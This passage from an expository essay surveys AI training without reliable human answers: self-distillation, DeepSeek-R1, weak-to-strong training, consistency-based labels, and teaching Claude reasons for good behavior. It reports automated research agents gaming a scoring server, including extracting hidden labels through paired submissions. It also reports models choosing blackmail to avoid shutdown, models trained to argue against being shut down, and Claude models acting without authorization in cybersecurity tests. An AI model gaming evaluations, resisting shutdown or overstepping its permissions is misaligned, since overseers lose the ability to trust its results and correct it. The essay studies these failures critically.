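Other reported gains may have little to do with the solution. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and one version of self-distillation trains the model to match, without a long chain of thought, a copy that uses one. In Adhinarta's tests, this raised Qwen3-8B's average on three competitions from 19.3% to 33.1% when the copy could see the solution, and to 44.6% when it couldn't. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found much the same in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. The model seems to have learned to reason at length, which it could already do in its other mode, and showing the copy the solution made the training less effective.

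### Noticing a problem and writing "wait"

Chi's better physics students said more often that they didn't understand something, and this usually led them to an explanation. Expressed doubt can also help a language model. In the companion study, Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway through, added a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Without a remark, almost none recovered if the model had already written 90% of the attempt. The remark didn't show where the error was, so the model had to find it or start again. The comparison with students is sound in this respect, since doubt prompts both to do work they might not otherwise do.

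But Chi's students also had a complete solution in front of them, and the better ones still found plenty to question. Their textbook's examples skipped steps, so they were most like the solutions without a chain of thought in Kim's experiment. With those solutions, the model's accuracy rose from 30% to 78%, and it wrote nearly as many doubt words as before. Perhaps a model still has to work out the missing steps in such a solution, but has little to do except summarize when it gets a full record of someone's reasoning. The evidence on people is also more mixed than Chi's small study suggests. Hu et al. (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, report that people who learn better tend to monitor their learning less accurately.

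Counting words like "wait" is a poor way to measure monitoring (keeping track of whether one's reasoning is going well). When reasoning models in the companion study expressed doubt without having hit an obvious error, GPT-5 judged them to be on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in reasoning models confirm an answer the model already has, and that usually fewer than 2% correct a wrong one. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that reopens the reasoning from one that only rechecks a settled answer. In one of the unguided texts that Kim and colleagues print, the model reaches a total it can't explain and neither reopens its reasoning nor rechecks the answer. It writes, "Wait, perhaps it's best to just accept that the total number is 40,320."

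Models can also express doubt in different words. When the companion study blocked nine doubt words, accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead. So Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count doubts in any wording. It found an average of 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 9.2 after SDPO. Expressed doubt therefore did fall after SDPO, but the counts don't show how much useful checking the model lost.

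One of SDPO's failures included a check that could not have caught the error. The task was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The model correctly worked out that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and that each column's digits must add up to 9. It then ignored the top-row condition and answered 1,000, when the right answer is 45. It wrote "Let me check", but checked only the example printed in the problem, which was already known to meet the conditions.

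A better measure is whether a model can find a known error. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models partial solutions and asked whether they were correct so far. Even with the full solution in view, the models flagged only 13–25.5% of the flawed partial solutions. But when asked to continue from an error with the full solution in view, they reached a valid solution 74.5–88.5% of the time. They could apparently use the solution to recover without recognizing the error, which makes them poor teachers of error-checking.

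### Supervising explanations that are already correct

A reviewer who read all 800 guided texts would have found every answer correct, and might have preferred these texts to the long, hesitant ones. The damage appeared only when the trained model tried new problems. Supervisors therefore have to check both whether an explanation is right and how a model performs after training on it. The test problems must also be unfamiliar, because a test limited to the same six kinds of chemistry question would have shown only success.

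Such tests need answers that somebody can verify. The companion study argues that outside feedback can make expressed doubt less important, because it can expose errors the model didn't suspect, but the study hasn't tested this. Without such feedback, a model that no longer routinely questions its own steps may pass its mistakes on to readers who can't spot them either.

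## Training without human demonstrations or reliable human answers

Some AI systems have become very strong without imitating people, but the best-known ones had a reliable measure of success. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced a program that learned the board game Go without data from human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

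The program's neural network takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates which side will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimate closer to the actual result. Because the search supplies good moves and the rules determine the winner, training doesn't need a human expert to demonstrate moves or correct the network.

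In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared their self-taught player with an identical network trained to predict human experts' moves, to see what human games would have added. The network trained on human games played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

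AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, though much of that margin probably came from a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and some hand-designed features. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. The human material may have limited Master's play, although the programs may have differed in other ways.

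### A language model rewarded for right answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started with far more human material than AlphaGo Zero. Its base model had learned from web pages and e-books, which included a lot of mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without the usual supervised fine-tuning first. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and also for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

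*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives several reasons for leaving out human reasoning examples. Such examples are hard to collect in large numbers, they can pass on human biases, and a model that imitates them may never find better methods that people don't use. They also often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. The jump in the AIME score shows that the model could improve without human examples. To show that the examples would have held the model back, DeepSeek would have to train a second copy on them first and then give it the same reinforcement learning.

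DeepSeek later added training examples in a more human style, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It took R1-Zero's own solutions, kept those with correct answers, and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand of these examples, then used further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to produce R1.

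| Test | R1-Zero | Base model trained on the rewritten examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese national olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, but results from the two competitions conflict on whether it reasons as well as R1-Zero. A separate reward for sticking to one language slightly lowered performance, so making the output more readable probably reduced performance somewhat. People mainly shaped the style of these examples, while the reasoning came from R1-Zero and the corrections from an answer key.

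DeepSeek was much more cautious where it had no reliable check. It left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to determine. It also avoided using a trained model to grade reasoning, since the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's faults. It used a trained grader for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For tasks with no reliable signal, DeepSeek went back to human-annotated data, followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

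### A weak teacher and a stronger student

If people can't judge a model's work reliably, their labels will contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of people. In weak-to-strong training, the small model labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The researchers also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with them.

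Suppose the task is to say whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the copy trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered, which researchers call PGR, is

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A student that is no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as the copy trained on correct labels scores 1. Even with a score of 1, this student would be wrong on a tenth of the solutions. Calculating the score requires correct answers, both to train the second copy and to test all three models.

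A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have a good idea of what a correct solution looks like. If no simple rule reproduces the teacher's mistakes, the student may use that idea instead of learning them. But if the teacher approves every long solution, the student can learn to do the same.

Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. When a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. In chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging because this task is the closest of the three to how companies train assistants.

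The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On language tasks, stopping the training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

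Unlike the learners in the studies of expertise reversal, the strong model here is more capable than its teacher. Training on the teacher's poor labels still usually made it perform better than the teacher, though not as well as correct labels would have. Human teachers could be a harder case. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably have a detailed representation of how people think, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than those of a small model. Their strong models were also trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human skill.

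### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method has a model label a set of examples itself, and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It tries to maximize

*U* = α × Σ ln *P*(label of example *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

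where α is a constant. Suppose the examples are proposed answers to arithmetic problems, including 408 and 418 for 17 × 24. If the labels call every correct answer "true" and every wrong one "false", the model can easily predict any label from the rest. If they are a random mixture, it can't. Calling both 408 and 418 true would count as a contradiction. This second term is necessary because a model can also predict the labels perfectly if they are all the same.

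The search usually begins with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels one more example, or relabels an old one, in light of the others. The program then resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if *U* has risen. To avoid getting stuck with a bad start, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers *U*, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels.

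The table shows how often Llama models gave the right label on new examples after training on labels from different sources. The tasks were to judge solutions to GSM8K problems, to recognize common misconceptions, to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
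| Mathematics | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Better answer | 65.5% (one person's choices) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The models did nearly as well with their own labels as with correct ones. They also did better with their own labels than with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were placed at random, perhaps because their own labels fitted a concept they already had.

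The comparison with people is strongest for the blog posts, where five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. In the last row, the researchers counted the majority view of four people as the right answer. The model's own labels therefore brought it closer to a human consensus than one person's labels did. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgment than people.

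The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and a grader trained on those labels supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one whose grader was trained on high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the study, Anthropic reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart.

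Human labels were more useful to the stronger model. A grader based on Sonnet did better on average when trained on 5,000 human labels than when trained on the model's own labels, while a grader based on Haiku did slightly worse. If expertise reversal applied to labels as well as demonstrations, the stronger model should have gained less from human labels than the weaker one. But people could still judge these answers, and human labels may lose their advantage once answers are too hard for people to judge.

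### When agreement selects a mistake

The children Siegler studied learned from explaining an answer when they had been told it was right. By analogy, it was predicted that training models on unverified answers would entrench mistakes. Training a model on labels that are consistent according to the model is a good test of this prediction, because nobody has verified the labels.

The method fails when the model's idea of the task isn't the one people have in mind. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model to pick the better of two poems. The model's labels were no better than guesses, since nothing about good poetry in general suggests that a poem should mention the sun.

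A more worrying failure occurs when a concept other than correctness fits the data well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of drawing labels out of a model without using correct answers. In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct solution from two, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, the models had to judge whether political statements were accurate. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

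Labels based on political leaning would be perfectly consistent with one another, so a search for consistency wouldn't reject them. Canavan and colleagues used small Llama models and didn't train them on the labels. They also replaced Wen's search with a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. Stronger models might separate the two concepts better, but the experiments still show that labels can be consistent and wrong in a way that someone without the answers wouldn't notice.

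Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement between a model's answers. The model tries a question several times, and the attempts that reach the most common answer earn the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose a model is trained on ten questions. On six of them, it is right half the time and its wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer is the most common. On the other four, it is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy starts at 42%. If training on each question runs to its limit, the model will always be right on the six and always wrong on the four, which raises its average by 18 points to 60%. Before training, eight attempts at any one of those four questions would have included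 the right answer about 94% of the time.

The prediction from Siegler's experiment depended on *p*, the share of answers that are right, but *p* isn't enough to predict the outcome here. A model that is right 30% of the time will improve if its mistakes are scattered and get worse if they coincide. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines a similar distinction across whole batches of questions, between errors in majority-vote rewards that have a shared component and errors that don't. Without a shared component, the errors may largely cancel out, and agreement can replace an answer key.

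Long training on agreement often fails to make a model more accurate, and can make it less so. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems. Agreement among the model's attempts rose much faster than when the researchers rewarded correct answers, but the extra agreement didn't make it more accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that accuracy rose at first, then collapsed just as the reward shot up. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

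*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that had to work out how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to every question, so all its attempts agreed, which earned the full reward.

This differs somewhat from the case of the children who explained their own wrong answers, because the model's reasoning about sucrose was correct and did not lead to the mistake. Its answers agreed because they were always 0, whatever the question. Anyone reading the output would notice that, but a believable mistake that every attempt shares, as in the four questions above, is much harder to catch.

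*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that training inevitably collapses in the long run when rewards are based only on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. It argues that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps as long as the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Some newer methods check for signs that the right answer is disappearing from the answers being voted on, or compare answers to related questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that such safeguards reduce the problem but still leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers.

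The prediction is therefore partly right. Training without verified answers can entrench mistakes, but it can also work nearly as well as training on correct answers when the model already understands the task and no other pattern in the data appears to fit better. Finding out which has happened requires correct answers.

### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server, which returned the fraction of the performance gap recovered. The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

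Two of the human researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Many of their methods combined the teacher's labels with the student's own knowledge. One, which scored 0.75, checked whether the teacher had given similar labels to examples that the student represented similarly. It then trained the student only on the half of the examples where labels and representations matched best. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and corrected it using the student's own preference.

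The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, then kept the one that scored best.
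- Some extracted correct labels from the server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one label changed, and the higher score revealed which label was right.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some of them. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit the test data even without cheating, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

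Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline in coding. A second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in coding, where the initial guesses the method relied on weren't good enough.

The team also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the detailed account it scored 0.78, well below the best. The team therefore seems not to have tested the best method at full scale, so this failure is weak evidence about whether that method would work there.

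The agents' success depended on scores from a server that stored the right answers. These scores played much the same role as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, but were easier to cheat. Anthropic hopes that methods found this way will carry over to tasks that nobody can score. The mixed results in coding and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggest that they may not.

### Drawing out knowledge and judging new work

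Weak-to-strong training and consistent labels help a model use what it has already learned. Skeptics reasonably argue that judging work nobody knows how to judge is a different problem, so the successes don't show that these methods can replace human judgment. The researchers largely agree. Burns and colleagues say that the teacher only has to elicit "what the strong model already knows", and Wen and colleagues expect a model's existing abilities to limit what their method can achieve.

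The model beat people at guessing the gender of a blog post's author, so in that sense the task was beyond human skill. But the model had presumably learned how men and women tend to write from a huge amount of text, and the researchers could check its guesses because the bloggers had stated their gender. A model may also have learned what economists would say about a plan for reforming a pension system, and a search for consistent labels might find that. But the model may not have learned whether the plan would work.

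The search would return a label anyway. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that consistency helps because it keeps a model close to what it learned in its original training. This is useful when that training contains the answer, but when it contains only a popular opinion, consistency should favor the opinion.

Ideally, a method would at least show when the model doesn't know the answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the opinions, so nearly all the variation in its scores should come from the mathematics. For every method that didn't use correct labels for the task, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation. A figure of 50% would mean that the scores were equally confident for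 both.

The two problems aren't completely separate. Judging new work often consists of making many familiar judgments, such as whether one line of a proof follows from the last. A model that reliably recognized invalid steps could check a proof that no person had the time or skill to follow. Current methods would first have to bring out that ability, and the Qwen3 models described earlier missed most flawed partial solutions even when shown the full solution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude didn't have to rely on such judgments, because Lean checked every step and the Lean community certified the result.

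Another option is to train on easier cases that people can judge. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple detector on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the detector ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers could measure this only because they had correct labels for the commands. They warn that in real use, without such labels, a method could keep failing unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

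Researchers could test these methods more realistically on questions whose answers nobody knows yet but people will soon learn, such as the results of experiments still in progress. They would have to choose a method and commit to its labels before the answers arrived, so neither they nor their agents could adjust the method to fit the answers.

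## Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior

Developers can't wait for a result to show how an AI model should have behaved in a difficult situation, as they can with an experiment in progress. Suppose a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Almost everyone would agree that the model shouldn't blackmail the executive. Other cases are less clear, and nobody can list them all in advance, so developers need training that also works in situations they haven't thought of.

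In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to teach a model why some actions are better than others. Their main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Without further training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

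Models that chose blackmail often gave reasons for it. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal. The model needed better reasons, not just more of them, because it had argued fluently for the wrong answer, like the child who argued that 2.43 is larger than 2.897.

### Refusals with and without reasons

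The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses to invented dilemmas much like those in the test. A model had checked that every response turned down the chance to misbehave, but this training reduced misbehavior only to 15%. Selecting responses with the grader Anthropic used in reinforcement learning from human feedback worked even less well, apparently because the grader was a poor judge of behavior in such situations.

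The team then added instructions to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and collected new responses. They removed the instructions before training the model on the responses. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they used three times as much text.

The model refused to misbehave in both sets of responses, but it gave more thought to why when it had the instructions. In one dilemma, answered without the instructions, it could sabotage a rival system for assessing damaged ship propellers. It declined, mainly because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In another, answered with the instructions, it could falsify performance data. It noted that this would break the rules, agreed that the measure was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels.

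### Advice, documents and stories

In the most efficient training set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a user who protects a regional power grid from hackers wants to raise the 10% limit on how much of the network automatic defenses can affect without human approval. The limit was set after an automatic response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a number. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve anything that could cause a serious outage, and it asks whether faster approvals would solve the problem.

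Sonnet 4 first wrote this advice when instructed to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A fresh copy of the model then rewrote the advice after being given the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the rewritten advice reduced misbehavior to about 1%, rounded to zero in the paper's introduction.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and they weren't based on blackmail or the other test scenarios.

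| Training set | Who wrote the reasons | Tokens | Misbehavior before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test | Claude, without special instructions | 30 million | 22%, 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | Claude, under instructions about values | 85 million | 22%, about 1% |
| Advice to users | Claude Sonnet 4, with the constitution in view | 3 million | 22%, about 1% |
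| Documents about the constitution, with some stories | Mostly Claude, with the constitution in view | Over 300 million | Over 60%, 25% (blackmail only) |

In another experiment that emphasized stories more, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers only blackmail and the training began from a less finished model.

The advice comes closest to self-explanation. Like Chi's physics students, the model was given a text and worked out what it implied for a case the text didn't mention. Training then taught the model to give similar advice without the text, as in self-distillation. The documents and stories are more like supplied explanations, because the model being trained only learned to predict text that a model had already written.

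People wrote the constitution but not the reasons for each case. Claude applied the constitution, and models did much of the checking. If Claude misread the constitution, the rewriting step could have repeated the mistake throughout the training set.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already trained models on their own reasoning about written rules. In deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model is given a request and OpenAI's safety rules, and writes a chain of thought about how the rules apply, followed by an answer. Another model, also given the rules, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, again using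 a grader that is given the rules.

The grader serves as an answer key, but it can check only whether an answer follows the rules, not whether the rules are right. Deliberative alignment also trains the chain of thought, whereas Kutasov's team turned the chain of thought off and trained only the explanations that users would see.

Later work has examined the unsafe behavior that remains after such training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 follow-up, attributes it to the base model, which is the model before its developer trains it to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its training data. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than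 Claude.

If so, changing what a model has read should change how it interprets later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this. They first trained models on documents about different sets of values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of behavior. The models adopted different values.

### Behavior outside the test

Explaining principles often helps students solve new kinds of problems, but Wylie's language learners got better only at stating the rule. A model could likewise memorize its constitution without following it. In Kutasov's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than the wording. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

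The team also used an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of models trained on 10 or 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. Training directly on such dilemmas improved the test score without making the model behave better in the audit, so the test became a worse guide to its behavior.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. On a separate test, *AM-Bench* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 85.4% of scenarios, compared with 99.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about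 the effect of teaching reasons.

Training close to a test can still generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to improve scores on public tests for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits and on larger models.

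Training on documents doesn't always help either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), grounding rules in stated values didn't prevent subtly misaligned answers. A model trained on such rules gave them 40.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for a model trained on bare rules and 1.0% for an ordinary model. Some of those answers were only politically sensitive, and none of the models misbehaved egregiously on that test.

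In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), which describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was making a general judgment, not repeating Kutasov's experiments. The judgment agrees with Kutasov's finding that training on dilemmas like those in the test had narrow effects, but it also suggests that teaching reasons hasn't solved the problem in practice.

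Events earlier that year support the same conclusion. By May, Anthropic had used the newer methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discusses incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models acted without authorization on real computer systems, and blames them partly on "motivated reasoning". Training a model to give good reasons evidently doesn't stop it from rationalizing when it has a task to finish.

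### A small test of stated reasons

In a smaller test of the same idea, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers, then asked it about other things, such as what gift to buy. The model boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training solution also included the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

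This result is weaker support for teaching reasons than it looks, because the sentence states a general policy without giving any reason for it. An irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set also raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Any experiment on reasons therefore needs a control group that trains on other text where the reasons would go.

They also taught a similar model to show concern for animals and, separately, to argue against being shut down. Both behaviors were strongest after training on responses that explained the reasons most explicitly, so training on reasons can strengthen bad behavior as well as good.

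The same experiments compared supplied reasons with the model's own. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each response, and either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model rewrote it to bring out the reasons. Training Qwen on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger behavior, while training it on its own rewrites lowered its score on a difficult science test less. The first result counts against the prediction that a model learns more from its own explanations, although the small Qwen model may have written worse ones, like Leppink's less knowledgeable students.

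Reasons may also help good behavior survive later training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li's models and trained them further on ordinary, harmless examples. The model that had only been fine-tuned on good responses lost up to 88% of its improvement on a test of agentic misalignment, while the one that had first been trained on documents about the values behind those responses lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

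### Separating reasons from variety and distance

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. But their advice set differs from their first set of dilemmas in at least three ways. It gives fuller reasons, probably covers more varied situations, and is less like the test because the user, not the model, has to act.

One of their results helps to separate these. Misbehavior was 19% when they skipped the final rewriting of the advice and about 1% when they included it. The users' questions were equally varied and far from the test in both cases, so variety and distance weren't enough on their own. But the rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them.

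The audit results are harder to interpret. The model trained on the largest set of dilemmas did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice, even though those dilemmas also contained careful reasoning about values. The difference could come from the advice set's variety, its distance from the test or the extra rewriting. Variety seems to matter at least a little, because adding unused tools and more varied instructions to Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks also improved behavior.

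A better comparison would use eight training sets, one for each combination of three choices:

- **Reasons:** each response explains why its action is right, or replaces the explanation with practical details of the same length.
- **Variety:** the dilemmas cover many kinds of situation, or only one.
- **Distance:** a user asks for advice, or the model itself has to act.

For example, in one version a hospital manager might ask the model whether to backdate a missed safety inspection. In the other, the model manages the records and could backdate the inspection itself. The right action would be the same in every version. All eight sets would contain the same number of responses and the same amount of text.

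The researchers would train several copies of a model on each set and audit them in situations written by people who hadn't seen the training data. The audit should score what the models do, not how they justify it, since training on reasons could make bad behavior sound better. The effect of reasons would be the average difference in scores between the four sets with reasons and the four without. Comparing the sets in pairs would also show whether reasons helped only when the situations were varied.

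*Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a control set of everyday advice, on topics like gardening and planning a trip, that is about the same size as its set of ethical advice. This control would show whether any thoughtful advice has the same effect. To test self-explanation, the researchers could add a ninth set in which another model writes reasons that make the same points as the model's own.

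People would still have to decide which actions are right. They could use only dilemmas on which a panel agrees, such as the backdated inspection, but the results might not apply to decisions whose consequences nobody on the panel could judge.

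## People who must learn from a system better than they are

Overseers could judge harder decisions if they learned from the models they supervise, but they would be learning from systems whose work they can't reliably check. The best evidence that experts can learn this way comes from chess, where programs have been stronger than any person for decades.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves

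DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself without human games, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that appear in AlphaZero's play but not in people's, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, so that the product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero compares many ways the game might continue. The researchers searched for the simplest *v* (the one with the smallest total weight) for which

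*v* · *z*(preferred line, step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line, step *t*)

at every step *t*. Such a concept might be the activity of White's pieces, if AlphaZero prefers lines that increase it. For things AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which favored ideas the program had learned late in its training.

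They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Someone may still have already thought of a concept that passed this filter.

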